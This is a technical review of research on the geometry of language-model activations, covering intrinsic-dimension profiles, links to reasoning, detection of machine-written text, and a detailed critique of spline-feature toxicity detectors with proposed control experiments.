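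Cheng, Doimo and colleagues examined five language models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). They took the last token's vector from each passage in samples of 10,000 passages, each 20 tokens long, and chose the scale for Gride separately for each model, corpus and layer. The estimated intrinsic dimensions were in the tens, although the vectors had 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the estimates had a broad peak that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth model, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

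Shuffling the words, which preserved their frequencies but destroyed the sentences, removed the peak. Untrained models had no peak either. Both results suggest that the profile depends on what a model has learned about language and not just on its architecture.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a linear toxicity classifier on the vectors of each layer. Accuracy levelled off within the peak in intrinsic dimension and stayed high in later layers. The dimension profile, computed from ordinary books and web text, could help narrow the search for a useful layer before anyone labels comments. Once labels are available, researchers can compare the layers directly by training a classifier on each one.

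Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over 15 model-corpus pairs. These pairs come from only five models, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent observations would be.

Valeriani and colleagues found meaning most clearly in layers where the intrinsic dimension was at a local minimum, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it first became available where the dimension peaked. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's method, which averaged over tokens and judged layers by nearest neighbours. Both findings can be true, because a linear classifier needs only one direction that separates toxic comments from harmless ones, while a neighbour test requires comments of the same class to be closest overall.

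### Whether the profile measures dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these profiles can't show the true dimension. Most neural network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they never stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can't increase dimension, for example by spreading a line out into a sheet. The true dimension of a whole layer's state should therefore stay the same or fall with depth, yet the estimates rise in early layers.

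They add a simpler argument for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. The vectors of these texts are isolated points, which form a set of dimension zero.

Isolated points do have dimension zero, but this matters less in practice. A dotted line also has dimension zero, yet it is reasonable to call it one-dimensional at any scale wider than the gaps. The Lipschitz argument is also weaker for a single token than for a whole layer. In a model that encodes position by rotation, such as Llama, texts that end in "you" at the same position all have the same last vector at the input. Those vectors differ after the first attention block, which adds information from the other words in each text. The last token's dimension at a usable scale can therefore rise without contradicting the theorem.

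Still, the estimates may rise for reasons other than a change in dimension. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts in early layers. If a vector's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.5, adding 2 to both lowers their ratio from 1.5 to 1.17 and raises the estimate based on that ratio alone from 2.5 to 6.5. Multiplying both distances by the same factor would not change the estimate.

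They also compared the profiles with an entropy that is high when variance is spread over many straight directions and low when a few directions dominate. The entropy rose and fell closely with the dimension estimates, so they suggest interpreting the profile as a description of how variance is distributed. Given this agreement across layers, a peak alone is poor evidence of a higher-dimensional surface, though the agreement doesn't prove that the two quantities measure the same thing.

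### Studies of reasoning in 2026

Several 2026 studies link intrinsic dimension to reasoning, but they measure different quantities on different objects.

Zhang and colleagues, working mainly with Qwen3, recorded the last-position vector at successive steps while a model solved school mathematics problems. The $k$-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension dipped in the middle layers. In a similar range of layers, a classifier trained on patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" could recognise the same pattern in words it had not seen. Removing selected middle-layer components reduced accuracy more than removing others did, which supports a causal role for those components. The experiment did not change the dimension separately, so it can't show that the lower dimension helps.

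*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also followed the last token from step to step, but with general prompts. Its nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension fell with depth, often to below ten. Models with lower estimates did not consistently reason better, but a score combining this dimension with the information content of the vectors and the dimension of the vocabulary embeddings had rank correlations above 0.9 with benchmark results.

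In both studies, successive vectors come from almost the same text, so they are not independent samples. If a vector's nearest neighbours are often the vectors just before and after it, the estimator may partly measure the path of one answer, which is close to a line.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared final-layer vectors from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reasoned step by step. For legal questions, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For science it barely changed, from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it was 501 in both. The local estimate of intrinsic dimension was 20 to 25 in every domain.

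These figures need checking. A value of exactly 501 in three separate conditions looks like a ceiling in the measurement. If so, the fall for legal questions could be larger than reported. Anderson states that the ratio of global to local dimension fell from about 10 to about 1 for law, but 274 components and a local dimension of 20 to 25 give a ratio of at least 11.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured trainable parameters instead. They trained Gemma 3 models on the same mathematics problems with 14 styles of solution. To vary the number of trainable parameters, they used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two smaller trainable ones. The dimension was the smallest parameter count at which training accuracy reached a common threshold. For the 4-billion-parameter model, three of the styles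 gave:

| Style of solution | Trainable parameters needed | Overall test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7% |
| Short explanation | 3.9 million | 33% |
| Program that a computer runs | 1.5 million | 46% |

Styles that needed fewer parameters usually gave better test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the perplexity of the solutions under the pretrained model. The first row exceeds the model's nominal size because, at full rank, LoRA's two matrices can contain more numbers than the matrix they modify. The measure therefore counts trainable parameters and is not a true dimension of the space of possible weights.

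These results can't be pooled to show that good reasoning is low-dimensional. Prasad and colleagues measured how large an update a model needs to learn a style of solution, and a small update could be enough whether the model's vectors filled 5 dimensions or 500. Even the studies that used neighbour estimates measured different things. Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers across unrelated passages, while Zhang and colleagues found that it dipped there across steps of problem-solving. Testing whether these results conflict would require collecting both kinds of vector from the same model and using the same estimator, scale and sample size.

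### Detecting machine-written text

In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) used intrinsic dimension to classify individual texts. They treated each text of about 300 tokens as a separate point cloud, with one vector per token. For English, the vectors came from RoBERTa, which has no causal mask.

Their main estimator measures how fast the total length of a network connecting the points grows as the number of points increases. For random subsets of different sizes, they computed the shortest tree that joins all the points. Plotting the logarithm of its length against the logarithm of the number of points gives a line with slope $\kappa$, and the estimated dimension is

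$$\hat m = \frac{1}{1 - \kappa}.$$

For points spread over a square, the length grows with the square root of their number, so $\kappa = \tfrac12$ and the dimension is 2.

Human-written texts had an average intrinsic dimension of about 9 in several languages with alphabets, and machine-written texts averaged about 1.5 lower. The detector was a logistic regression on this one number, which amounts to choosing a cut-off. Anyone can inspect this rule, but it explains the decision only in the predictive sense, since it doesn't show which property of the writing lowers the dimension.

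The formula also makes the detector sensitive to small errors in the slope. A dimension of 9 corresponds to a slope of 0.889 and a dimension of 7.5 to 0.867, so the two classes differ by only about 0.02. An error of 0.01 would move an estimate of 9 to about 8.3 or 9.9. Short texts are especially difficult because they provide few points for fitting the line.

The estimated dimension also depends on the estimator and the genre. With the $k$-neighbour estimator, human-written stories from Reddit scored 11.6 ± 1.2 and answers from Stack Exchange 12.1 ± 1.0. A cut-off chosen for the tree-based estimator would therefore not work for the $k$-neighbour estimator, and the variation within a genre is not much smaller than the reported gap between human and machine text.

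A low dimension doesn't necessarily indicate a machine author, either. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling human-written text lowered the estimates, although they used different models and compared many passages rather than the tokens of one. Text generators have also changed much since 2023. A cut-off from that period would need new tests on current models, edited machine text, unfamiliar genres, and short or ungrammatical human writing.

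## Computing seven geometric features from each layer

Tulchinskii and colleagues summed up a whole text in one number. Balestriero and colleagues instead compute seven numbers in every layer of a language model, based on the regions in which the text's tokens lie. They call these numbers spline features and need no labelled texts to compute them.

### The calculation

Only the gate projection matters here, because the signs of the gates define the regions of a gated block. Let $\mathbf{w}_k$ be the gate row of unit $k$, $K$ the number of units, and $\mathbf{x}_t$ the normalised vector of token $t$. For each layer:

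1. Multiply every token's vector by the gate projection. The result is a table of gates $\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. The model computes this table anyway.
2. For each token, find the fraction of gates that are positive:
$$p_t = \frac{\#\{k : \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_t > 0\}}{K}.$$
3. Divide the absolute value of each gate by the length of its row, which gives the distance to that unit's boundary. Keep only the smallest distance for each token:
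$$\delta_t = \min_k \frac{|\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_t|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert}.$$
4. Summarise $p_t$ over the tokens with four numbers and $\delta_t$ with three.

For a single text, the whole procedure fits in a few lines of PyTorch:

```
gates = X @ W.T
frac = (gates > 0).float().mean(dim=1)
near = (gates.abs() / row_length).min(dim=1).values
features = [frac.mean(), frac.min(), frac.max(), frac.std(),
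            near.min(), near.mean(), near.std()]
```

Take a layer with gate rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), no biases, and a text of three tokens. Both rows have length $\sqrt2$.

| Token | Gates | Fraction positive | Distances | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 3 | 1 | 0.71, 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −2, 2 | 0.5 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (−2, −1) | −1, −3 | 0 | 0.71, 2.12 | 0.71 |

The third and fifth columns give the seven features:

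| Feature | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean fraction | 0.5 |
| 2 | minimum fraction | 0 |
| 3 | maximum fraction | 1 |
| 4 | standard deviation of the fraction | 0.5 |
| 5 | minimum distance | 0.71 |
| 6 | mean distance | 0.94 |
| 7 | standard deviation of the distance | 0.41 |

The standard deviations here divide by the number of tokens minus one, as PyTorch does by default. Dividing by the number of tokens would give 0.41 and 0.33. With the default, a text of one token has no standard deviation, so features 4 and 7 are "not a number".

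### Where the formula and the code differ

The formulas of Balestriero and colleagues average the sign of each gate, which is +1 or −1, but their code averages ones and zeros. If no gate is exactly zero, the mean sign equals $2p_t - 1$, so the formulas would give 0, −1, 1 and 1 for the first four features of the example.

This makes little difference within one experiment. A decision tree depends only on the order of the values, which stays the same, and a linear classifier can adjust its weights. But a classifier trained on one version will give wrong scores on the other.

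The accompanying text also describes the average as running over the embedding dimension, but the code averages over units. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 embedding coordinates and 11,008 units per layer. One of the two printed listings won't run because it misspells the function that takes the maximum, but the other is correct.

Padding is a more serious problem because it causes no error message. To process several texts at once, software usually adds meaningless tokens to the shorter ones until they match the longest. The published code does not exclude these tokens, so they would enter every mean, minimum and maximum, and a comment's features would depend on the other comments in its batch. One can check for this by computing the features of a short comment alone and then again in a batch with a longer one. The two results should agree apart from rounding error.

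Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many feedforward blocks, so a layer doesn't apply the same gate rows to every token. One has to either compute separate features for each expert or pool the experts, and the published method covers neither option.

### Size and cost

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have 32 layers each, which gives 7 × 32 = 224 features per text. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, which gives 560. The number of features doesn't depend on the length of the text. Balestriero and colleagues cut texts off after 1,024 tokens to save computation, so an insult after that point can't affect the features.

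They report these average times per text:

| Layers used | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.061 s | 0.066 s |
| First three | 0.005 s | 0.006 s |

The six existing toxicity detectors in the comparison took between 0.005 and 0.017 seconds. The spline features are therefore slower than all six when computed from every layer, but about as fast as the quickest when computed from three. The three-layer version scored lower at detection.

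Running the language model probably accounts for most of the time, since using about a tenth of the layers cuts the time to about a tenth. The features add little work. In Llama 2 7B, computing one gate takes 4,096 multiplications, and turning it into a sign and a distance takes only a few more operations. But the published code recomputes the length of every gate row each time it runs. These lengths depend only on the weights, so computing them once and storing them is enough.

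### What the features leave out

For a text of 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 7B computes about 361 million gates, and the features reduce them to 224 numbers. The most important information lost is which unit each gate belongs to. If the token (0, 2) in the example became (0, −2), its gates would change from −2 and 2 to 2 and −2. Unit 1 would then be on instead of unit 2, but all seven features would stay the same.

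*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss when it adapts feature 1 to image classifiers. For each channel (a unit applied at every position in the image), it records the fraction of positions where the channel is active. The equivalent for text would be to average over tokens but not over units. In the example, unit 1 is active for one token in three and unit 2 for two in three. Replacing (0, 2) with (0, −2) swaps these values, so the per-unit version detects the change.

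It is also far larger. Llama 2 7B would need 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 numbers per text, and a classifier with that many inputs can easily memorise its training data. Norrenbrock and colleagues compress their values before using them.

The fraction also ignores magnitude, because a gate of 0.01 counts as much as a gate of 10. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that a small number of very large unit outputs capture much of the important behaviour in gated layers. It also reports that about half of these outputs are positive and half negative, but all have a positive gate, so the fraction doesn't distinguish the two groups.

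The features also don't identify which token is responsible for a value. The minimum fraction of 0 in the example comes from the third token, but it would be the same if that token came first. Saving the position of each minimum and maximum along with its value recovers part of this information. For a mean, one can list each token's contribution. Even then, the position is only a starting point, since a token's vector also contains information from the words before it.

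Balestriero and colleagues call the features interpretable, and it is easy to describe how to compute them. But we can't tell from the definition of the minimum fraction, for instance, what about a comment would produce a value of 0.31 in layer 14, or why toxic comments should have a lower or higher value.

### Text length

In a model with a causal mask, adding words to the end of a text leaves the vectors of the earlier tokens unchanged. Features 2 and 5 are minima, so they can only fall or stay the same, and feature 3 can only rise or stay the same. Adding the token (0.1, 0) to the example would reduce the minimum distance from 0.71 to 0.07.

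The effect can be large. Suppose each token independently has a 5% chance of having a fraction below some value. A comment of 10 tokens then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such token, and a comment of 100 tokens has a 99% chance. If toxic and harmless texts in a dataset differ in length, these three features can separate them without any information about toxicity.

Means don't drift in this way, but they dilute the effect of a few unusual tokens. Ten abusive tokens in a text of 1,000 can change feature 1 by at most 0.01 through their own fractions. Dropping the minima and maxima therefore removes the features most likely to pick up one abusive phrase in a long text.

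Readable features do not stop a classifier from relying on such shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Some used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into parts that are supposed to match recognisable concepts. These classifiers were also susceptible to shortcuts in the datasets.

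Several checks are cheap:

- Train a classifier on the number of tokens alone. If it comes close to the spline classifier, length may explain much of the result.
- Compute the features from the same number of randomly chosen tokens in every text and see how far the score drops.
- Replace each minimum with the 5th percentile over tokens and each maximum with the 95th, which depend much less on length.
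- Compare toxic and harmless texts of similar length from the same source.

### A few unusual tokens

Some extreme values may be unrelated to a text's meaning. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that massive activations in Llama 2 7B occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. According to *House of Cards* (2024), when a text begins with the usual start marker, they occur at that marker instead of the first word, but still occur at the first full stop. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such activations are hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those of other tokens.

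The start marker has the same vector in every text, so in each layer its fraction and distance are the same for every text. If its fraction is usually the lowest, feature 2 will have nearly the same value for every text and be useless to a classifier. Sun and colleagues add that normalisation turns different tokens with massive activations into nearly the same sparse vector. The first full stop could then also contribute a value that hardly depends on its sentence. If so, features 4 and 7 might partly reflect whether a comment contains a full stop, which could well differ between hasty insults and edited prose.

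It isn't obvious in which direction massive activations push the distances. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large coordinate moves a token away from every boundary in a layer, provided that every unit gives that coordinate enough weight. Their proof leaves out normalisation, which can reverse the result. Add a third unit to the example with gate row (0, 1), which ignores the first coordinate, and compare the tokens (2, 1) and (20, 1):

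| Token | Nearest boundary before RMSNorm | Vector after RMSNorm | Nearest boundary after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.71 | (1.26, 0.63) | 0.45 |
| (20, 1) | 1.00 | (1.41, 0.07) | 0.07 |

The large coordinate accounts for nearly all of the length that RMSNorm allows, so the other coordinate shrinks and the token ends up close to the third unit's boundary. Which effect dominates in a real layer depends on that layer's weights.

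Recording which token sets each minimum and maximum in a few hundred texts would show whether it is nearly always the start marker or the first full stop. If it is, one can recompute the features without those tokens and retrain the classifier. The tokens to leave out vary between models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* places Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B in a different group from Llama 2 7B.

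### Distances and vector length

With no biases, the distance to a unit's boundary is $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and the unit's row. Doubling the three vectors in the example leaves features 1 to 4 unchanged but doubles features 5 to 7, to 1.41, 1.89 and 0.82.

Plain RMSNorm would remove the problem within a layer, but the learned gains bring it back. The gains also differ between layers, so a larger mean distance in layer 20 than in layer 5 doesn't show that the tokens in layer 20 are better separated from their boundaries.

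Dividing each distance by the length of the vector that enters the gate projection gives a value that depends only on the angle. For the three tokens, these values are 0.32, 0.71 and 0.32. If a classifier performs much worse with them than with the original distances, it was probably relying on vector length.

Scale also affects how the classifier trains. A regularised logistic regression penalises large weights, so features whose values are all tiny tend to have little effect on its predictions. Standardising each feature over the training texts, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, prevents this.

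### The nearest of thousands of boundaries

In a trained layer, the minimum distance will usually be far below the typical distance because it is taken over thousands of units. Suppose the 11,008 gate rows of a Llama 2 7B layer pointed in random directions and every token had length 64, as it would after plain RMSNorm. The median distance to a boundary would be about 0.67, but the distance to the nearest one would average about 0.0001. Trained rows aren't random, so real values will differ from these rough estimates.

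Feature 5 takes a second minimum, over tokens. In the random model, its average is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so doubling a text's length would halve the average. Its standard deviation would be as large as its average, which would make it an unreliable measure even of length.

Rounding could also matter, because models often store numbers in a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. In this calculation, rounding a token's coordinates would cause errors of around 0.001 in a distance, which is ten times the distance to the nearest boundary. Recomputing the gates for some texts with 32-bit numbers would show whether features 5 to 7 are stable.

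The minimum distance may be irrelevant to what the layer does, even when it is exact. A unit's output passes through zero at its boundary, so crossing the boundary normally changes little. The minimum distance therefore usually describes one of the least active units in the layer, whereas the large outputs in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* come from the most active ones.

One experiment by Balestriero and colleagues weakly supports these doubts. They tested how well a classifier could identify the source of a text, such as legal documents, computer code or general-knowledge questions, from each feature alone. Every feature worked well, but feature 5 was slightly less informative than the others. Noise, rounding or a constant start marker could each explain the small difference. The sources also differ in typical length and punctuation, so good performance on this task is not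 evidence that the geometry itself is informative.

One can test whether the nearest boundary matters by setting its unit's output to zero and measuring the change in the layer's output, then repeating this for the unit with the largest output and for a few random units. If the nearest unit has the smallest effect, as one would expect, a broader measure is preferable. This could be the median distance over all units, or the number of boundaries within a fixed radius of each token, which is a simplified, single-layer version of the density measure that Fahradyan and colleagues use. With a radius of 1, the tokens in the two-unit example have counts of 1, 0 and 1. This count still ignores how much each unit contributes, but a single inactive unit can change it by at most one.

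## Testing the spline features as a toxicity detector

The seven features can be computed without labels, but turning them into a toxicity score requires labels. Balestriero and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features for three tasks: separating toxic from harmless texts in a mixture they assembled, assigning Jigsaw's six labels, and identifying the source of a text. The classifiers were logistic regressions, called linear below, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

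### The Omni-Toxic mixture

The main experiment used a mixture of texts called Omni-Toxic. Its harmless texts include about 15,000 general-knowledge questions from a dataset called Dolly and 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of code, court opinions, patents, scientific abstracts and other writing. Some of its toxic texts are Jigsaw comments that raters labelled toxic. The others are copies of the same 20,000 Pile documents, each with one hateful sentence inserted at a random position. These sentences come from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of statements about social groups.

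All detectors scored the same test texts, and the results are averages over five runs. The last six rows show publicly available toxicity classifiers, all fine-tuned from small BERT-family models.

| Detector | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B features, all layers, linear | 99.18% |
| Mistral 7B features, all layers, linear | 98.45% |
| Llama 2 7B features, first three layers, random forest | 94.68% |
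| Mistral 7B features, first three layers, random forest | 93.73% |
| s-nlp | 82.08% |
| ToxRoberta | 79.87% |
| citizenlab | 78.38% |
| martin-ha | 73.57% |
| nicholasKluge | 73.48% |
| unitary | 65.20% |

Balestriero and colleagues give 95.68% for the three-layer Llama 2 detector in their text but 94.68% in their table. The table's figure is almost certainly right, because they also report a lead of 12.6 points over the best existing classifier, which scored 82.08%.

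The Llama 2 model was the chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid harmful output. Mistral 7B had not been trained this way and did nearly as well, so the result doesn't seem to depend on such training. The loss in performance from using only three layers is harder to judge because the classifier also changed from linear to random forest.

### Jigsaw on its own

The Jigsaw test is narrower, because toxic and harmless texts alike are Wikipedia comments. Balestriero and colleagues trained a linear classifier on part of the data and tested it on the rest, averaging over three such splits. With Llama 2 7B features, the ROC-AUCs in percent were:

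| Training labels used | Toxic | Severe toxic | Obscene | Threat | Insult | Identity hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81.82 | 82.31 | 83.18 | 65.53 | 81.63 | 71.24 | 77.62 |
| 10% | 87.32 | 91.49 | 89.38 | 75.81 | 88.95 | 84.85 | 86.30 |
| 100% | 88.49 | 96.29 | 91.02 | 91.87 | 90.79 | 91.20 | 91.61 |

Mistral 7B features gave averages of 74.04%, 86.09% and 91.76%. Detecting threats required the most labels. With 2% of the labels, the Mistral detector scored 54.99% on threats, barely better than guessing.

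The row for all labels comes from the 2023 version of the paper. The 2024 version reports much higher averages on the official Jigsaw test set, 99.88% with Llama 2 7B and 99.85% with Llama 2 70B. At an average of 91.61%, the detector puts about one in 12 pairs of comments in the wrong order, compared with about one in 830 at 99.88%.

Extra labels can't explain this difference, because the 91.61% result already used all of them. A stronger classifier might explain part of it. The jump is also large enough that someone should check that no official test comments were in the training data. Until then, the cross-validated figures are the safer estimate of how well the features work on Jigsaw.

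### Identifying where a text comes from

In the third task, the classifier had to identify which of seven sources a text came from. Five were parts of the Pile (computer code, mathematics, legal documents, biomedical abstracts and patents), and the other two were the Dolly questions and Jigsaw's clean comments, which had none of the six labels. Each classifier trained on 70% of the texts. The linear classifiers averaged above 98%, and they distinguished clean Jigsaw comments from everything else with a ROC-AUC of 99.33% using Llama 2 features and 98.68% using Mistral features.

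The task needed very few labels. In one test, only 1% of the training texts had labels, and the classifier labelled the rest itself and retrained on the results. Only one mathematics text was labelled at the start, yet the Llama 2 version identified mathematics with a ROC-AUC of 99.31%. For computer code, the figure fell only from 99.76% to 98.60%.

Balestriero and colleagues also ran their ablations on this task, removing layers or features to see which mattered. They found that each feature works by itself and that the first few layers together were almost enough to identify every source. For mathematics, any feature from any layer was enough. These ablations show which layers and features distinguish patents from code, but not which ones respond to toxicity, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same.

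The result also weakens Balestriero and colleagues' argument that a linear model with only 224 inputs should be much more robust than a large fine-tuned classifier to a shortcut in the data. Toxic examples tend to come from poorly monitored websites, so the large classifier may learn to recognise the website. The 224 inputs identify the source of a text almost perfectly, so having few inputs doesn't prevent the linear model from learning the same shortcut.

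### What a source detector would score

It is possible to work out how well a detector could do on Omni-Toxic by recognising sources alone. Since ROC-AUC is a share of correctly ordered pairs, the figure for a mixture is a weighted average of the figures for its parts:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,q_j\,\mathrm{AUC}_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the toxic texts that belong to group $i$, $q_j$ the share of the harmless texts in group $j$, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ the result for those two groups alone.

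Suppose half the toxic texts are Jigsaw comments and half are altered Pile documents, and the harmless texts are only the Pile documents and Dolly questions. Suppose also that a detector ignores toxicity and gives a high score to anything resembling a Wikipedia comment, a medium score to Pile documents and a low score to Dolly questions.

| | Against Pile documents | Against Dolly questions |
|---|---|---|
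| Toxic Jigsaw comments | 100% | 100% |
| Altered Pile documents | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom-left cell, the detector performs no better than chance because it can't detect the inserted sentence. That cell covers about 29% of all pairs and lowers the overall ROC-AUC to 85.7%, which is still higher than that of any of the six existing classifiers.

But source recognition can't fully explain the 99.18%. Even if the other three cells were perfect, the bottom-left cell would have to reach at least 97.1%. For the three-layer Llama 2 detector, the minimum is 81.4%. Under these assumptions, the features must respond to the inserted sentence in some way, though not necessarily because it is hateful.

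By the same calculation, an existing classifier that recognised every toxic Jigsaw comment but missed every inserted sentence would score 75%. Five of the six scored between 73% and 82%, so they may classify comments well but miss a single inserted sentence in a long document.

### Were the clean comments included?

The calculation above left out Jigsaw's clean comments, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Omni-Toxic includes them. The main text lists them among the harmless texts in the headline experiment. But according to an appendix caption, the headline set did not contain them, and a separate result with them added was only 89.80%. Readers could settle this by checking in the paper's code repository, SplineLLM, which files the script for the headline experiment loads as harmless texts.

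The overall result of 99.18% fits much better with a headline set that left out most or all of the clean Jigsaw comments than with one that included them all. The source-identification task used about 201,000 clean comments. If all of them were in the headline set, they would make up 85% of its harmless texts, and pairs of one toxic and one clean Jigsaw comment would account for about 43% of all pairs. In cross-validation, the linear classifier ordered 88.49% of such pairs correctly. At that rate, the overall result could not exceed 95.1%, even if the classifier ordered every other pair correctly.

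The official-test result on Jigsaw suggests the opposite, because a classifier that scores the reported 99.99% on the toxic label should have no trouble with clean comments. But in that case, adding clean comments shouldn't have lowered the result to 89.80%. It is hard to see how all of these numbers could be right.

### Mislabelling or a lost shortcut

Balestriero and colleagues blame the weaker separation on Jigsaw's labels, which they believe contain many errors. They list five comments that Jigsaw labels as clean but their classifier flagged. Three are plainly abusive, but the other two are debatable. One tells a sports fan to "keep crying", and the other asks another editor what is wrong with them. Because all five were chosen from the flagged comments, they show that errors exist but not how common they are.

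A comment labelled clean that is really toxic should get about the same scores as other toxic texts, so about half of its pairs with them would count as errors even for a good detector. Clean comments make up 85% of the harmless texts, so a fall from 99.18% to 89.80% would require about 22% of them, or some 44,000 comments, to be mislabelled. Wrong labels can also harm training, so the share needed might be lower. On the official test set, though, the 99.99% for the toxic label allows an error rate of about 0.03% at most. Both rates can hold only if the official test labels are far cleaner than the rest.

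The other explanation is that the classifier lost a shortcut. Without the clean comments, every Jigsaw comment is toxic, so resembling a Wikipedia comment is a perfect sign of toxicity. With them included, most Jigsaw comments are harmless, so the resemblance is misleading. One would therefore expect a large fall, and the source-identification results show that the features contain the shortcut.

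The two explanations could both be partly true, and a small study would show how much mislabelling contributes. New raters could judge 500 randomly chosen comments labelled clean, without seeing the detector's scores. If 22% of such comments are really toxic, the raters should find about 110, give or take 20. If they find only ten, mislabelling can't be the main reason.

### What the inserted sentence gives away

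Any English sentence, whether hateful or about the weather, would stand out in the middle of a Python program. The features come from a language model that has learned which words tend to follow which, so they could detect the interruption without detecting the hate. Style could also make the hateful sentences detectable. ToxiGen is machine-generated, and the two of its sentences that Balestriero and colleagues print in full lack capital letters that an edited document would have, and one also lacks an apostrophe.

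Breaking the results down by type of document would help show whether the detector is responding to a change of style. An English sentence should stand out more from code or mathematics than from a court opinion, so if the detector works well on altered code and poorly on altered legal documents, it is probably responding to style. Similar results for all types of document would make this explanation less likely.

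Document length is another problem. If the toxicity experiment cut documents at 1,024 tokens, as the source experiment did, a sentence inserted after that point would not change the document's features. In a 2,048-token document, half of all random insertions would fall after the cut. If a share $f$ of the insertions falls after the cut, the ROC-AUC for altered against original documents can't be much above $1 - f/2$. The minimum of 97.1% derived above therefore limits $f$ to about 6%. Court opinions, patents and code files are often far longer than 1,024 tokens, so one should check whether the sentences were inserted before or after the documents were cut.

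The existing classifiers may have been at a greater disadvantage because BERT-type models usually process at most 512 tokens. If the software dropped the rest, they never received many of the inserted sentences. ToxRoberta comes from the project that produced ToxiGen, so it should detect these sentences when they are in its input, yet it scored only 79.87%. A fairer procedure would run each classifier on overlapping windows of the document and keep the highest score.

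The spline classifier learned from texts in the same mixture as the test texts, but the existing classifiers did not. For example, s-nlp learned from about two million examples from three Jigsaw competitions. This difference in training data may explain part of the 17-point gap. Retraining the best existing classifier on the spline classifier's training texts would show how much of the gap remains.

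The split between training and test texts may also distort the results. When software assigns texts at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing, a document and its altered copy end up on opposite sides in 42% of cases. This overlap might lower the results rather than inflate them, as overlap usually does, because the two texts are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A classifier that had memorised the original would call the altered copy harmless. Overlap between the inserted sentences could still inflate the results, because the classifier may recognise a ToxiGen sentence that occurs in both training and test documents.

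### Controls, in the order to run them

The following controls would show how much of the result is due to toxicity. The first three change the data, so they should come before any comparison with baselines. Otherwise the same shortcuts will raise the scores of both the detector and the baselines.

1. Compare texts from the same source. For Omni-Toxic, this means toxic against clean Jigsaw comments and altered against original Pile documents, with a separate ROC-AUC for each. The Dolly questions have no toxic counterpart and should be left out. If the detector scores far lower on the separate comparisons than on the mixture, it was using the source.

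2. Insert harmless sentences as well. ToxiGen also contains harmless statements about the same social groups, which makes them ideal for this purpose. Each document then exists in three versions: the original, one with a harmless sentence and one with a hateful sentence in the same place. Suppose the average scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Most of the rise would then come from the interruption. The number to report is the ROC-AUC between the two altered versions, and a value near 50% would mean that the detector responds only to insertions.

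3. Match the lengths. Some of the features drift with the number of tokens, and an insertion makes any document below the cut longer. Each hateful sentence should have a harmless partner with the same number of tokens, and each toxic comment a clean one of nearly the same length.

4. Split by document. All versions of a document belong on the same side, and so do all documents that received the same ToxiGen sentence. For Jigsaw, duplicate and near-duplicate comments should stay together.

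5. Run simple baselines on exactly the same splits. One is the number of tokens alone. Another is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs, which can pick up insults directly. The most important is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's own activations, for example on the average token vector of one layer. If the word counts do as well as the spline features, the geometry isn't needed. If the probe does clearly better, the seven features have discarded information that the model had.

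6. Test on a dataset that played no part in training, preferably one that other people collected and labelled. The cut-off should stay where it was, because an operator who switches on a detector can't readjust it for comments that nobody has labelled yet.

The Jigsaw cross-validation already satisfies the first control, since all its texts are Wikipedia comments. It is therefore the best evidence that the features contain some information related to toxicity. But length, capital letters or swear words could still explain the result, and without a probe on the same splits we can't tell whether 91.61% is good or poor for Llama 2.

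### Newer detectors that use internal activations

No one seems to have published an independent reproduction of these toxicity results. Norrenbrock and colleagues reused one of the features, but for images. Several groups have explored other ways to detect harmful text from a language model's internal signals.

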